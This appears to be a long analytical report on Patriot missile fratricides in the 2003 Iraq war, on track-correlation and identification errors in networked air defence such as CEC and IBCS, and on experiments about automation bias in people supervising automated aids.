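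After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so some units put their launchers on standby and left the engagement software in automatic mode. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference on 2 April caused the system to report a false ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare, but because they were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position, found no ballistic missile, and homed on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White.

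Central Command published less. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's findings that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary did not explain the misidentification. According to Thomas Ricks's newspaper report, which the AI Incident Database also reprints, the summary came out more than 20 months after White's death because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

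The difference between the two versions matters for prevention. A working IFF exchange might have corrected the label if the software misclassified the aircraft itself. But if Hawley is right that the track came from interference, no aircraft was at that position to answer a challenge, so the Hornet's transponder was of little use. Neither version includes an IFF result or the number of seconds the director had. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, he was in contact with his batteries, but he either did not know or forgot what mode they were in.

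An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because, in its view, he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. He also doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units fired on eleven tracks during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and the other two were the Tornado and the F/A-18, so 18 per cent of the engagements were fratricides. The F-16 incident is excluded because the battery never fired. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that, according to Central Command, Patriot units held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

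Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for two events in eleven trials runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. That interval assumes that the engagements were independent, which is doubtful because the batteries shared a design and the Army changed its procedures after the first fratricide. The percentage therefore cannot support a comparison with Aegis or with Patriot's record in another war.

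The share of Patriot shots that hit friendly aircraft does not measure the danger to a friendly pilot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so two losses amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights, although many of those aircraft never came within range of a Patriot. A pilot would care more about the loss rate per flight, but the share of shots is the better guide for someone deciding how far to trust a "missile" label on the screen. Both errors arose from faults that could recur, so they were serious enough to act on without an exact rate.

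### Undisciplined automation and rote drills

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the fratricides. He described the crew's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed knowledgeable staff and watched crews train, but ran no experiment. Its assessment is an informed explanation by specialists. The assessment agrees with Vane's suspicion of poor vigilance and "absolute trust in automation", but that agreement adds little to the evidence because Vane had already told the team what he suspected.

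Hawley first blames the designers for "undisciplined automation", by which he means automating functions without regard for the effect on the people who would work with them. Operators received whatever tasks the software could not handle. Nobody had worked out what those tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how reliable the software and crew would be together. Operational tests had shown before the war that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor told crews about it in training. Testers assumed without checking that operators would compensate. Developers meanwhile kept looking for technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence, for the classifier, which was then rule-based.

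On this account, the crews' automation bias came from how the Army had prepared them. Patriot's culture encouraged soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills", in which crews repeated fixed procedures without having to judge an ambiguous track. It called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army made the problem worse by putting inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing quoted by Government Executive, the attention to Scuds after 1991 meant that the officers who directed Patriot engagements trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for following aircraft declined.

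This led Hawley to his best-known conclusion, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) define human control as "positive" only if the decision to fire or hold fire results from conscious problem solving rather than from going along with the machine's recommendation. By this definition, a crew member who presses the button at every prompt does not have positive control, even though the weapon cannot fire without him.

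The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made similar recommendations. Its full report is classified, but a summary became public in 2005 and Hawley quotes the main points. The board wanted Patriot to move from a fully automated approach towards a "man-in-the-loop" one, with operators aware of the engagement process and able to control it. It also wanted simulations to confront crews with confusing situations and surprises they hadn't been briefed on. The two proposals depend on each other, because requiring a crew to approve each shot achieves little if the crew has never practised questioning how the system labels a target.

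### Training, rules or missing links

It is uncertain whether bad training caused the fratricides. In the Tornado case, the strongest evidence that it did is the British board's judgement that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A crew that knew about the earlier misclassifications might have held fire for some seconds or asked the neighbouring battery what it could see. However, the time available is disputed, and while one minute is enough for a short radio call, ten seconds is hardly enough to read the display. Waiting is also dangerous if the missile is real, and the board's summary does not weigh that risk.

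The case against the classification rules and the missing links is stronger than the case against training. The board states that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but says only that a fuller air picture would have made recognition more likely. Narrower criteria might have kept the false symbol off the screen. These safeguards work before the crew has anything to decide, whereas training has to help soldiers who already believe a missile is about to kill them find a reason to doubt it. The Army's lessons-learned briefing also supports giving the rules and links more weight. It describes electronic identification as having "low reliability" and too many points of failure, and urges commanders to avoid leaving batteries on their own.

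The causes of the F/A-18 shootdown are harder to separate. Interference started the sequence, and better shielding or filtering might have stopped it. A more practised director might have remembered that a ready launcher would fire. But the arrangement was itself dangerous, because an order to ready a launcher had the same effect as an order to fire. At Dhahran, even skilled operators could not have detected the clock drift from the console, though a clear instruction to restart the system would have been enough to prevent the failure.

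Hawley traces the crews' failings to decisions that designers, testers and commanders made years earlier, although others often cite him as treating training as the root cause. In 2007 he argued mainly for deeper training as the remedy. Ten years later he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and that reliable supervision of a complex automated system may be unreasonable to expect. Laboratory experiments on complacency, discussed later, bear on that doubt.

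Training seems to have been the last barrier, and a weak one. Better training would probably have reduced the risk, but it could not have replaced a working transponder or a shared air picture. Conversely, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) cites the Navy's research after the Vincennes incident, which found that poorly skilled operators could not properly understand a situation however good their displays were.

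### What the Army changed

The most direct fix was a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a replacement for the practice of putting launchers on standby. The control removes the ambiguity that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, but it does not ensure that the operator has grounds for giving or refusing consent.

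The Army also changed who makes the decision. It tried out a fire coordination centre in the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because two people in a van could no longer manage the air battle alone. The Air Force took authority over Patriot shots after the second fratricide and still held it in 2017. The head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning covering every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

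New software called Post-Deployment Build 6 was meant to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed. When soldiers tested it in 2006, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, including dropped tracks, wrong correlations and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. This is the closest thing to a trial of the repairs, but it cannot settle the argument about causes because the test crews had not reached their training objectives. Their mistakes could reflect the software, the preparation or both, and Hawley warns that poor preparation makes it harder to separate these causes in test results.

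Training changed less than equipment did. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team demonstrated a programme of deliberate practice, in which expert instructors took crews through hard cases. Units could later buy the additional simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Soldiers still moved to other posts before becoming experts. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, concluded after a later test that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

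Hawley gives an administrative reason for the imbalance. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the Army requires the programme manager to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors the work. When the fault lies in training or procedure, the evaluator can inform the responsible command but cannot demand a plan. Problems labelled "training issues" in tests could therefore go unresolved for years while the equipment passed its reviews.

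By 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is not always right, and he thought this might be its most important change. He also reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced a situation they had not been trained for.

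## Errors in shared tracks, from the 1990s to today

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked the wider air picture, a problem the US armed forces had been working on since the 1970s. A network fills gaps in what one crew can see, but it also passes one unit's mistakes on to the others. It adds another source of error because two radars can give different positions for the same aircraft.

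### Finished tracks and raw measurements

According to *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002), the Navy has since 1977 run a research programme on coordinating the air defence of a group of ships. Its best-known product is the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University conceived. The laboratory's account, *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), describes allied forces with perhaps 50 sensors in one theatre, each with a slightly different view because of mountains, clutter and distance. The engineers wanted every unit to have the same air picture. They also wanted a ship to be able to fire at an attacker that its own radar had never detected, using another ship's radar to guide the interceptor.

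Units on Link 16 exchange finished tracks, so the receiving crew doesn't see the measurements used to produce them. To avoid duplicates on the network, one unit normally reports each track and the others do not.

CEC sends the measurements themselves. Each ship shares the range, bearing and elevation of the echoes that belong to a track, and a processor on every ship combines them into a composite track, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. The ships run the same calculation on the same data, so they should produce the same picture. If one radar loses an aircraft behind a mountain, measurements from the others keep the track going. IFF replies enter the calculation in the same way.

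This requires precise timing and much faster communications than an ordinary link provides. The 1995 design put a caesium clock on each unit and kept the clocks within microseconds of one another. It also aligned the sensors automatically by comparing local and remote measurements, a process called "gridlock".

In June 1994, near Puerto Rico, one Aegis cruiser used another cruiser's radar data to engage a drone, the first engagement of its kind. This was an easy case because the drone flew high and the testers had put the firing ship in a mode that forced it to rely on the other ship's data. In harder scenarios, some with sea-skimming drones and jamming, the missiles got close enough to destroy the target "in almost all cases". The laboratory that conceived the system and ran the tests gives no count, and it had a stake in the outcome.

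The laboratory describes firing on remote data as "essentially transparent" to the operators, who do not have to do anything differently. That reduces their workload, but it may also keep them from noticing whose radar they are relying on. The CEC display does show which sensors contribute to a track, if someone selects that track.

CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, but evidence on its current performance is limited. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office for the 2024 fiscal year, found too little data to judge the versions on Zumwalt-class destroyers, Ford-class carriers and Aegis ships. When the Navy tested the Zumwalt version in December 2023, equipment on a supporting unit failed, so the test did not meet one of its main aims, evaluating how CEC distributes data.

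### How one aircraft becomes two

Even small registration errors can put a track hundreds of metres from its aircraft. Suppose ship A's radar has a bearing bias of 0.3 degrees and is tracking an airliner 100 km away. Since 0.3 degrees is 0.00524 radians, the track appears about 520 m (100,000 m × 0.00524) to one side of the aircraft. The error is proportional to distance, so at 20 km it would be only about 105 m.

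Ship B's radar points correctly, but its reports arrive two seconds late and the receiving computer treats them as current. The airliner flies at 250 m/s, so B's track is up to 500 m behind it. Software can correct for a known delay by moving the track forward along its course, but if the sender's clock is two seconds wrong, the 500 m error returns.

Suppose the correlation rule treats two tracks as one aircraft when they are no more than 600 m apart. With either error alone, the rule would still match the tracks. The combined effect of the errors depends on the airliner's course, because the bearing bias moves the track sideways as seen from ship A, while the delay moves it back along the flight path.

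| Airliner's course | Distance between the two tracks | Result with a 600 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards or away from ship A | about 720 m | Two aircraft |
| Across A's view, with the errors pulling the tracks apart | about 1,020 m | Two aircraft |
| Across A's view, with the errors shifting both tracks the same way | about 20 m | One aircraft |

In the last case, the tracks agree almost perfectly, although both are about 500 m from the airliner. Agreement between two radars therefore does not prove that either is accurate.

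In the first case, an airliner heading for ship A appears as two aircraft at 100 km. The gap between the tracks caused by the bearing error narrows as the airliner approaches, and at about 63 km it falls below 600 m and the software joins them. The crew sees a second aircraft for roughly two and a half minutes before it disappears. If only one of the two tracks carries the IFF reply, the other looks like an unidentified aircraft flying beside an airliner. A hostile aircraft shown twice can also draw interceptors that the defence needs elsewhere.

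A threshold of 1,100 m would prevent all of these splits. But it could also merge two aircraft flying 900 m apart, such as an airliner and a fighter sent to inspect it, into one track, and the label for one would then cover both. Comparing heights, speeds and courses helps to separate them, but no fixed distance prevents both splits and mergers.

Removing the bias is better. If A's tracks are consistently 0.3 degrees clockwise of B's across many aircraft, software can estimate the difference and subtract it. But it estimates the bias from pairs of tracks it has already matched to the same aircraft. If enough of those matches are wrong, the correction will be wrong too, and the software will apply it to every track from that radar.

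### Labels on the wrong aircraft

A network attaches an identity to a track, and the track can start following the wrong aircraft. When two aircraft pass close to each other, the software has to decide which new echo continues which track. If it gets this wrong, the tracks swap aircraft, and each aircraft is shown with the other's identity. The screen still shows two smooth paths crossing, one friendly and one hostile, so the crew sees nothing odd. A new IFF challenge after the crossing can expose the swap if the friendly aircraft's transponder works. Reusing a track number can mislead people in a similar way, as may have happened with Iran Air Flight 655.

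Tracks also become outdated when reports stop. The software usually "coasts" the track, moving it forward at its last known speed and course. Suppose the airliner disappears from radar for 20 seconds while turning at one degree per second. Its coasted track travels 5 km in a straight line and ends about 870 m from the aircraft, beyond the 600 m threshold. The next echo therefore opens a new track with no identity, while the old track continues, still labelled "friendly", with no aircraft at its position. CEC reduces this problem by using other ships' measurements, but only while the network works. Links between ships failed before an American cruiser shot down a fighter over the Red Sea in 2024.

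Two units may also give the same aircraft different labels. For example, one may receive an IFF reply and call it friendly, while the other gets no reply and calls it "assumed hostile". If the network always keeps the latest label, a mistake can replace a correct identification. Giving priority to "hostile" lets one nervous crew decide for everyone, while giving priority to "friendly" protects an attacker that someone has mislabelled. When there is time, a person with identification authority should see the conflict, because it is useful information.

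CEC was designed to avoid such conflicts. An operator on one unit enters identification rules based on IFF replies, speed, and position relative to borders and airways, and every ship in the network applies them. Their identifications no longer conflict, but an error in the rules reaches every ship. If the operator enters an airway in the wrong place, all of the ships can mislabel the same airliner.

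False tracks also add up across a network. If each of ten ships produces two an hour, every crew in an unfiltered network has to deal with twenty an hour. The laboratory's engineers found that a rate one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, so they added further filtering.

### One report counted twice

Ship A measures an aircraft's position with a typical error of 100 m and sends the report to ships B and C. Ship B passes it on, so C receives it twice. If C's software treats the two copies as independent measurements, it adds their information:

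1/σ² = 1/100² + 1/100², which gives σ = 100/√2, or about 71 m.

The actual error is still 100 m, because nobody has measured anything new. Four copies would give a stated error of 50 m. In a network with loops, A's report can also come back to A, whose crew may take it for confirmation from another ship.

A track with a falsely small stated error may look accurate enough to fire on when it is not. It can also disrupt correlation, because many systems scale the matching threshold to the stated errors. If a system sets the threshold at three times the combined error, two tracks with errors of 100 m each have a combined error of 141 m and a threshold of 424 m. If double counting has reduced one of the stated errors to 71 m, the threshold falls to 367 m. Two tracks of the same aircraft that are 400 m apart would have matched with the correct errors, but now appear as two aircraft.

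Tracks can still have correlated errors after duplicate messages are deleted. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which is about teams of robots and not air defence, lists several causes of such errors, including relayed information, shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common models of how a target moves. For example, two radars that exchange no data may both use a model in which an aircraft flies straight. When the aircraft turns, both tracks lag towards the outside of the turn, so their errors are similar.

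*Covariance intersection* is a cautious way to combine tracks when nobody knows how far their errors are related. Each track has an estimated position *x* and a covariance matrix *P*, which describes the uncertainty in each direction. The method chooses a weight *ω* between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes the combined uncertainty smallest, and calculates:

*P*⁻¹ = *ω* *P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*) *P*₂⁻¹

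*x* = *P* (*ω* *P*₁⁻¹ *x*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *P*₂⁻¹ *x*₂)

The inverse of *P* measures information. Ordinary fusion adds the information from the two reports, while covariance intersection takes a weighted average of it. With two copies of the 100 m report, the average of 1/100² and 1/100² is still 1/100², so the stated error stays at 100 m whatever the weight. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same case, with variances of 1, to show how the method avoids stating a gain in precision that may not exist.

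If the two reports really were independent, averaging them would reduce the error from 100 m to 71 m, but covariance intersection would still give 100 m. This loss of accuracy matters less when two radars view the target from different directions. Suppose one has an error of 50 m east to west and 500 m north to south, and the other has the reverse. Fusion that assumes independence gives an error of about 50 m in both directions, and covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 70 m. That is larger by a factor of √2, but far smaller than the 500 m error that either radar has in its weak direction.

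Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), recovers some of the lost precision by treating the independent part of the error separately from the part that the tracks may share. Another way to recover precision, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends where possible, is to send the difference between each measurement and what the track had predicted, because these differences are closer to independent than finished tracks are. CEC's raw measurements have a similar advantage. The book also recommends continually checking the stated errors against the observed ones. In the double-counting example, the squared error would average twice the stated variance, and testers could detect this by tracking an aircraft whose true position they know.

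Covariance intersection relies on each source reporting its error correctly. If a radar with a 0.3-degree bias reports an error of 100 m, the combined track can be badly wrong. The method also does not decide which tracks belong together, so the robots in the maritime study match tracks before combining them. The formula applies to positions and speeds and cannot determine whether an aircraft is hostile.

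### From the Single Integrated Air Picture to IBCS

In 2000 the US military set up the Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) effort to deal with these errors across all the services. Its director, Colonel Stephen Fairbairn, said in a briefing that the central requirement was for every object to have exactly one track identifier. Fairbairn (2006), in *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, listed "duals" (one aircraft shown twice), "swaps" (two aircraft with exchanged identities) and "merges" (two aircraft shown as one) as possible causes of fratricide.

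Fairbairn blamed ambiguous written specifications. Programmers could interpret the same text in different ways, so systems that all followed the standard might still handle a track differently. The programme first tried to write a specification for every platform, but judged this very risky and far too expensive. It then built a computer model of how a correct system should behave, which the services could use to write and test their software. Fitting that model into existing ships, aircraft and batteries was difficult because many had limited computing power and bandwidth.

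SIAP also measured the accuracy of identities separately from "commonality", the degree to which units share the same picture. A network has high commonality if every crew sees the same label, even if that label is wrong.

Funding for SIAP ended after the 2011 fiscal year, but U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021) still gives SIAP's goal, a single integrated air picture, as the purpose of CEC. The Army's command network, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), had been one of the planned first users of the SIAP model.

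Soldiers tested IBCS in New Mexico and Texas from March to May 2016. DOT&E reported that for most of the sustained operations phase the workstations showed several false tracks while only one test aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to identify the real target. IBCS also had "significant problems with dual tracks" on Link 16 and with deciding which unit should report a track. The soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the people who held identification and engagement authority, so they could not rely on them to help resolve the confusion.

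Workstations froze as well, and a typical repair took about 13 minutes. A subsonic cruise missile covers 100 km in about half that time. When a network relay failed, the crew lost the use of any radar or launcher connected through it.

DOT&E did not explain what caused the false tracks. It called the software immature and unstable, but it also criticised the training, as did 40 per cent of the operators surveyed. Some of the difficulty may therefore have come from operators' unfamiliarity with the equipment. An Army spokesman in Defense News' *Army falls behind with new anti missile command system* (2017) said that unexpected results were not uncommon outside a controlled environment and that giving the system to soldiers would help the Army correct them.

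Soldiers tested IBCS again from July to September 2020, according to DOT&E. DOT&E's annual programme assessment, *Army Integrated Air & Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, records that deficiencies in some critical capabilities delayed the start of the formal operational test from September 2021 to January 2022. DOT&E reported that the Army then split the test into two phases because of known software faults, and planned to use only the second to judge how well the integrated defence worked. IBCS received approval for full-rate production in April 2023, although DOT&E still wanted the Army to correct deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections.

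The results of that operational test are classified, so it is hard to tell whether the duplicate tracks of 2016 still occur. In its report for the 2024 fiscal year, DOT&E left its classified assessment unchanged. It also judged a November 2023 test campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the simulation tools for a new radar were not ready.

The successes are easier to find in public sources. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025), which carries material from the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, reports that the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) has succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015. Pierce's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025) describes a flight test on 2 October 2025 in which soldiers used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missiles. The flight test completed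 a follow-on operational test.

These tests show that the network can guide an interceptor to a target. They are weaker evidence that the air picture is accurate, because they involved one or two targets rather than a crowded sky. The 2016 soldier test included two missile flight tests that fall within the period of the manufacturer's perfect record, so a system can pass its flight tests while its operators are seeing false tracks.

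DOT&E described a harder trial, planned for 2026, as the first chance to run several new types of radar and launcher on one IBCS network. That would also give registration errors more chances to appear. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* says that a report on one of the new radars will come before the Army issues that radar to units on Guam, but the report will also be classified.

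Live trials can cover only a small part of what a network may meet, as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges, so testing depends heavily on simulation. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2025), an audit of seven air and missile defence projects, found that most relied on static models tested with predefined data. Such tests are useful for finding known faults, but they can easily miss a combination of bias, delay and duplicate reports that nobody thought to test. In a call for proposals due in December 2025, the Army's missile procurement office, PEO Missiles and Space, still listed the single integrated air picture among the operational gaps it was trying to close.

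### When a learned model inherits the picture

All of these errors can occur without machine learning. CEC combined measurements using statistical methods that engineers had chosen, and DOT&E's findings on IBCS do not concern a learned model. The concern about learned models is therefore based on how information moves through a network, not on accidents that such models have caused.

A learned model might improve correlation. A simple rule uses only distance, but a model could weigh height, speed, manoeuvres and radar signature together and recognise that two tracks 720 m apart are one airliner. However, if all its training data came from well-aligned radars, a bias of 0.3 degrees would be a distribution shift. The model might then mistake the displacement for the aircraft's behaviour and score the airliner as an aircraft leaving its corridor. If developers trained the model on a network's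 old labels, it would also learn past swaps and misidentifications as correct.

Inherited identities can do more damage than inherited positions. Suppose one in ten unidentified aircraft in some airspace is hostile, and ship A sees one behave in a way that is nine times as common among hostile aircraft as among others. The observation multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the probability is now 50 per cent.

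Ship A sends the label "possible hostile" over the network. A model on ship B uses that label as an input and returns its own warning, and ship C receives both. If C's software counts them as separate observations, it multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by nine twice, and the probability becomes 90 per cent. A third copy would raise it to almost 99 per cent. In the earlier example, in which killing a friend was nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the threshold for firing was 90 per cent, so repetition alone has raised the aircraft from well below the threshold to the point of firing.

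Calibrating each model separately would not prevent this. A's estimate of 50 per cent and B's estimate may both be perfectly calibrated, but C still gets the wrong answer by treating them as independent. Asking the three crews whether they agree would not help much either, since all of them would have seen the same label.

The network could send each identification with a record of which unit made the observation, with what sensor and when. C's software could then count A's observation once, however many units had repeated it. The crew would also need to see this record, because "three ships report hostile" sounds like strong evidence, while "one ship observed it and two passed it on" would give them a reason to send a new IFF challenge or ask a fighter to take a look.

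## What experiments found about people who supervise automation

A note saying which ship observed an aircraft helps only if a crew member reads it and acts on it. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1940s, mostly in laboratories with simulated machines. Few of these machines used machine learning, and none of the experiments took place in a real air battle. The results are evidence about how people behave with an imperfect aid, but they don't measure how often a learned model would be wrong.

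### Why watching is harder than doing

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in a short paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate. Designers also ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

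Watching is difficult even for someone with nothing else to do. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

Taking over is also difficult because manual skill fades without practice, and the operator usually has to take over when something unusual is happening. An operator who has followed an aircraft by hand remembers what it did and which clues led to its label, but one who has only monitored the software sees the label and must reconstruct the rest, perhaps in seconds. Bainbridge added that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more evidence than a person, the person has no good way to check that decision in real time.

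In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Other volunteers, who had only the gauges to watch, did well in both conditions. The busy volunteers seem to have moved their attention to where they thought it was needed, which is sensible as long as the software works. Air defence crews are usually busy too, as the crew of the Vincennes was.

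### Missing what the machine misses, and following it when it is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a crew overlooks a missile because the software never opened a track. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a crew fires at an airliner because the software labelled it a missile.

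Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simple simulator on their own with people who had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, half of them with the aid. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

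Participants without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events. Those with the aid missed 2.44 and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The table converts Skitka's averages into correct responses. The "about 6.0" is the unaided group's total minus the other two rows.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
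|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall, because its users gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the events where it failed. But if each error caused by the aid did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary slip, the students without it did better. In air defence the ratio could be far higher, since an ordinary slip may mean a few seconds' delay, while following a wrong label may mean shooting down an airliner. According to the summary of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the total score.

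The students thought that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain these errors. Those who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Someone can follow a wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauge, looked but discounted it, or looked without taking it in. Telling people to look addresses only the first cause.

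Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, studied the same problem in military work under time pressure. Tests of a simple aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight showed signs of automation bias, and more automation did not always improve the controllers' performance. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued against high levels of automation in time-critical command work because people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution. Her argument applies best when the person has time to look for such evidence. A crew facing a short-range ballistic missile may have no time to work out its own answer, with or without the aid.

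### An aid that can only say "friend" or "unknown"

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Xiaochun Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied identification more directly, using an infantry aid that works much like IFF. A soldier points the aid at someone, and it shows "friend" if a transponder answers and "unknown" if none does.

Twenty-four participants used a simulated version of the aid whose reliability changed during the experiment. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was at each stage, and this half adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others did. Participants who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not directly predict how much they relied on it.

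Hollands worked at Defence R&D Canada, the Canadian defence ministry's research agency. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, the agency's summary of its research on such aids, Bryant (2009) reports a further experiment on how to display reliability. Participants were better at telling targets apart when the display showed reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown as part of its answer rather than separately. For an air defence display, this suggests making an uncertain label look uncertain on the track itself instead of putting a percentage in another window.

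### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether military aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice they believed came from a human analyst or an AI, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

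People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice in an estimated 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for those with slightly more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge rely on it too much, and knowledgeable people judge it more accurately.

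The rise and fall is clear, but its interpretation is less certain. A changed answer shows reliance on the advice, which is a mistake only if the advice was wrong. The participants also had little skill of their own to rely on, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. One result does support the idea of better judgement. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more AI background were better at accepting the right corrections, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

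Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, their statistical model predicts that in easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey participants 18.2 per cent.

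Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. There are other possible explanations. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets answered three years later and received course bonus points for taking part. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage.

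The paper also reports that cadets and the public refused correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds included AI advice, which gives only about 524 trials with AI advice in total. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as refusing its advice.

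### Rejecting good advice

Other experiments show more clearly that people do reject good advice from machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion". They asked volunteers to predict how well business students would do on their course, and let some volunteers see a statistical model's forecasts first. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat their own forecasts.

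This matters for air defence because false alarms give crews good reason to distrust their warning systems. In the earlier example from the 2003 Iraq war, about four in five missile alarms would have been false. A crew that learned to doubt those alarms would usually be right, but might also hold fire on a real missile.

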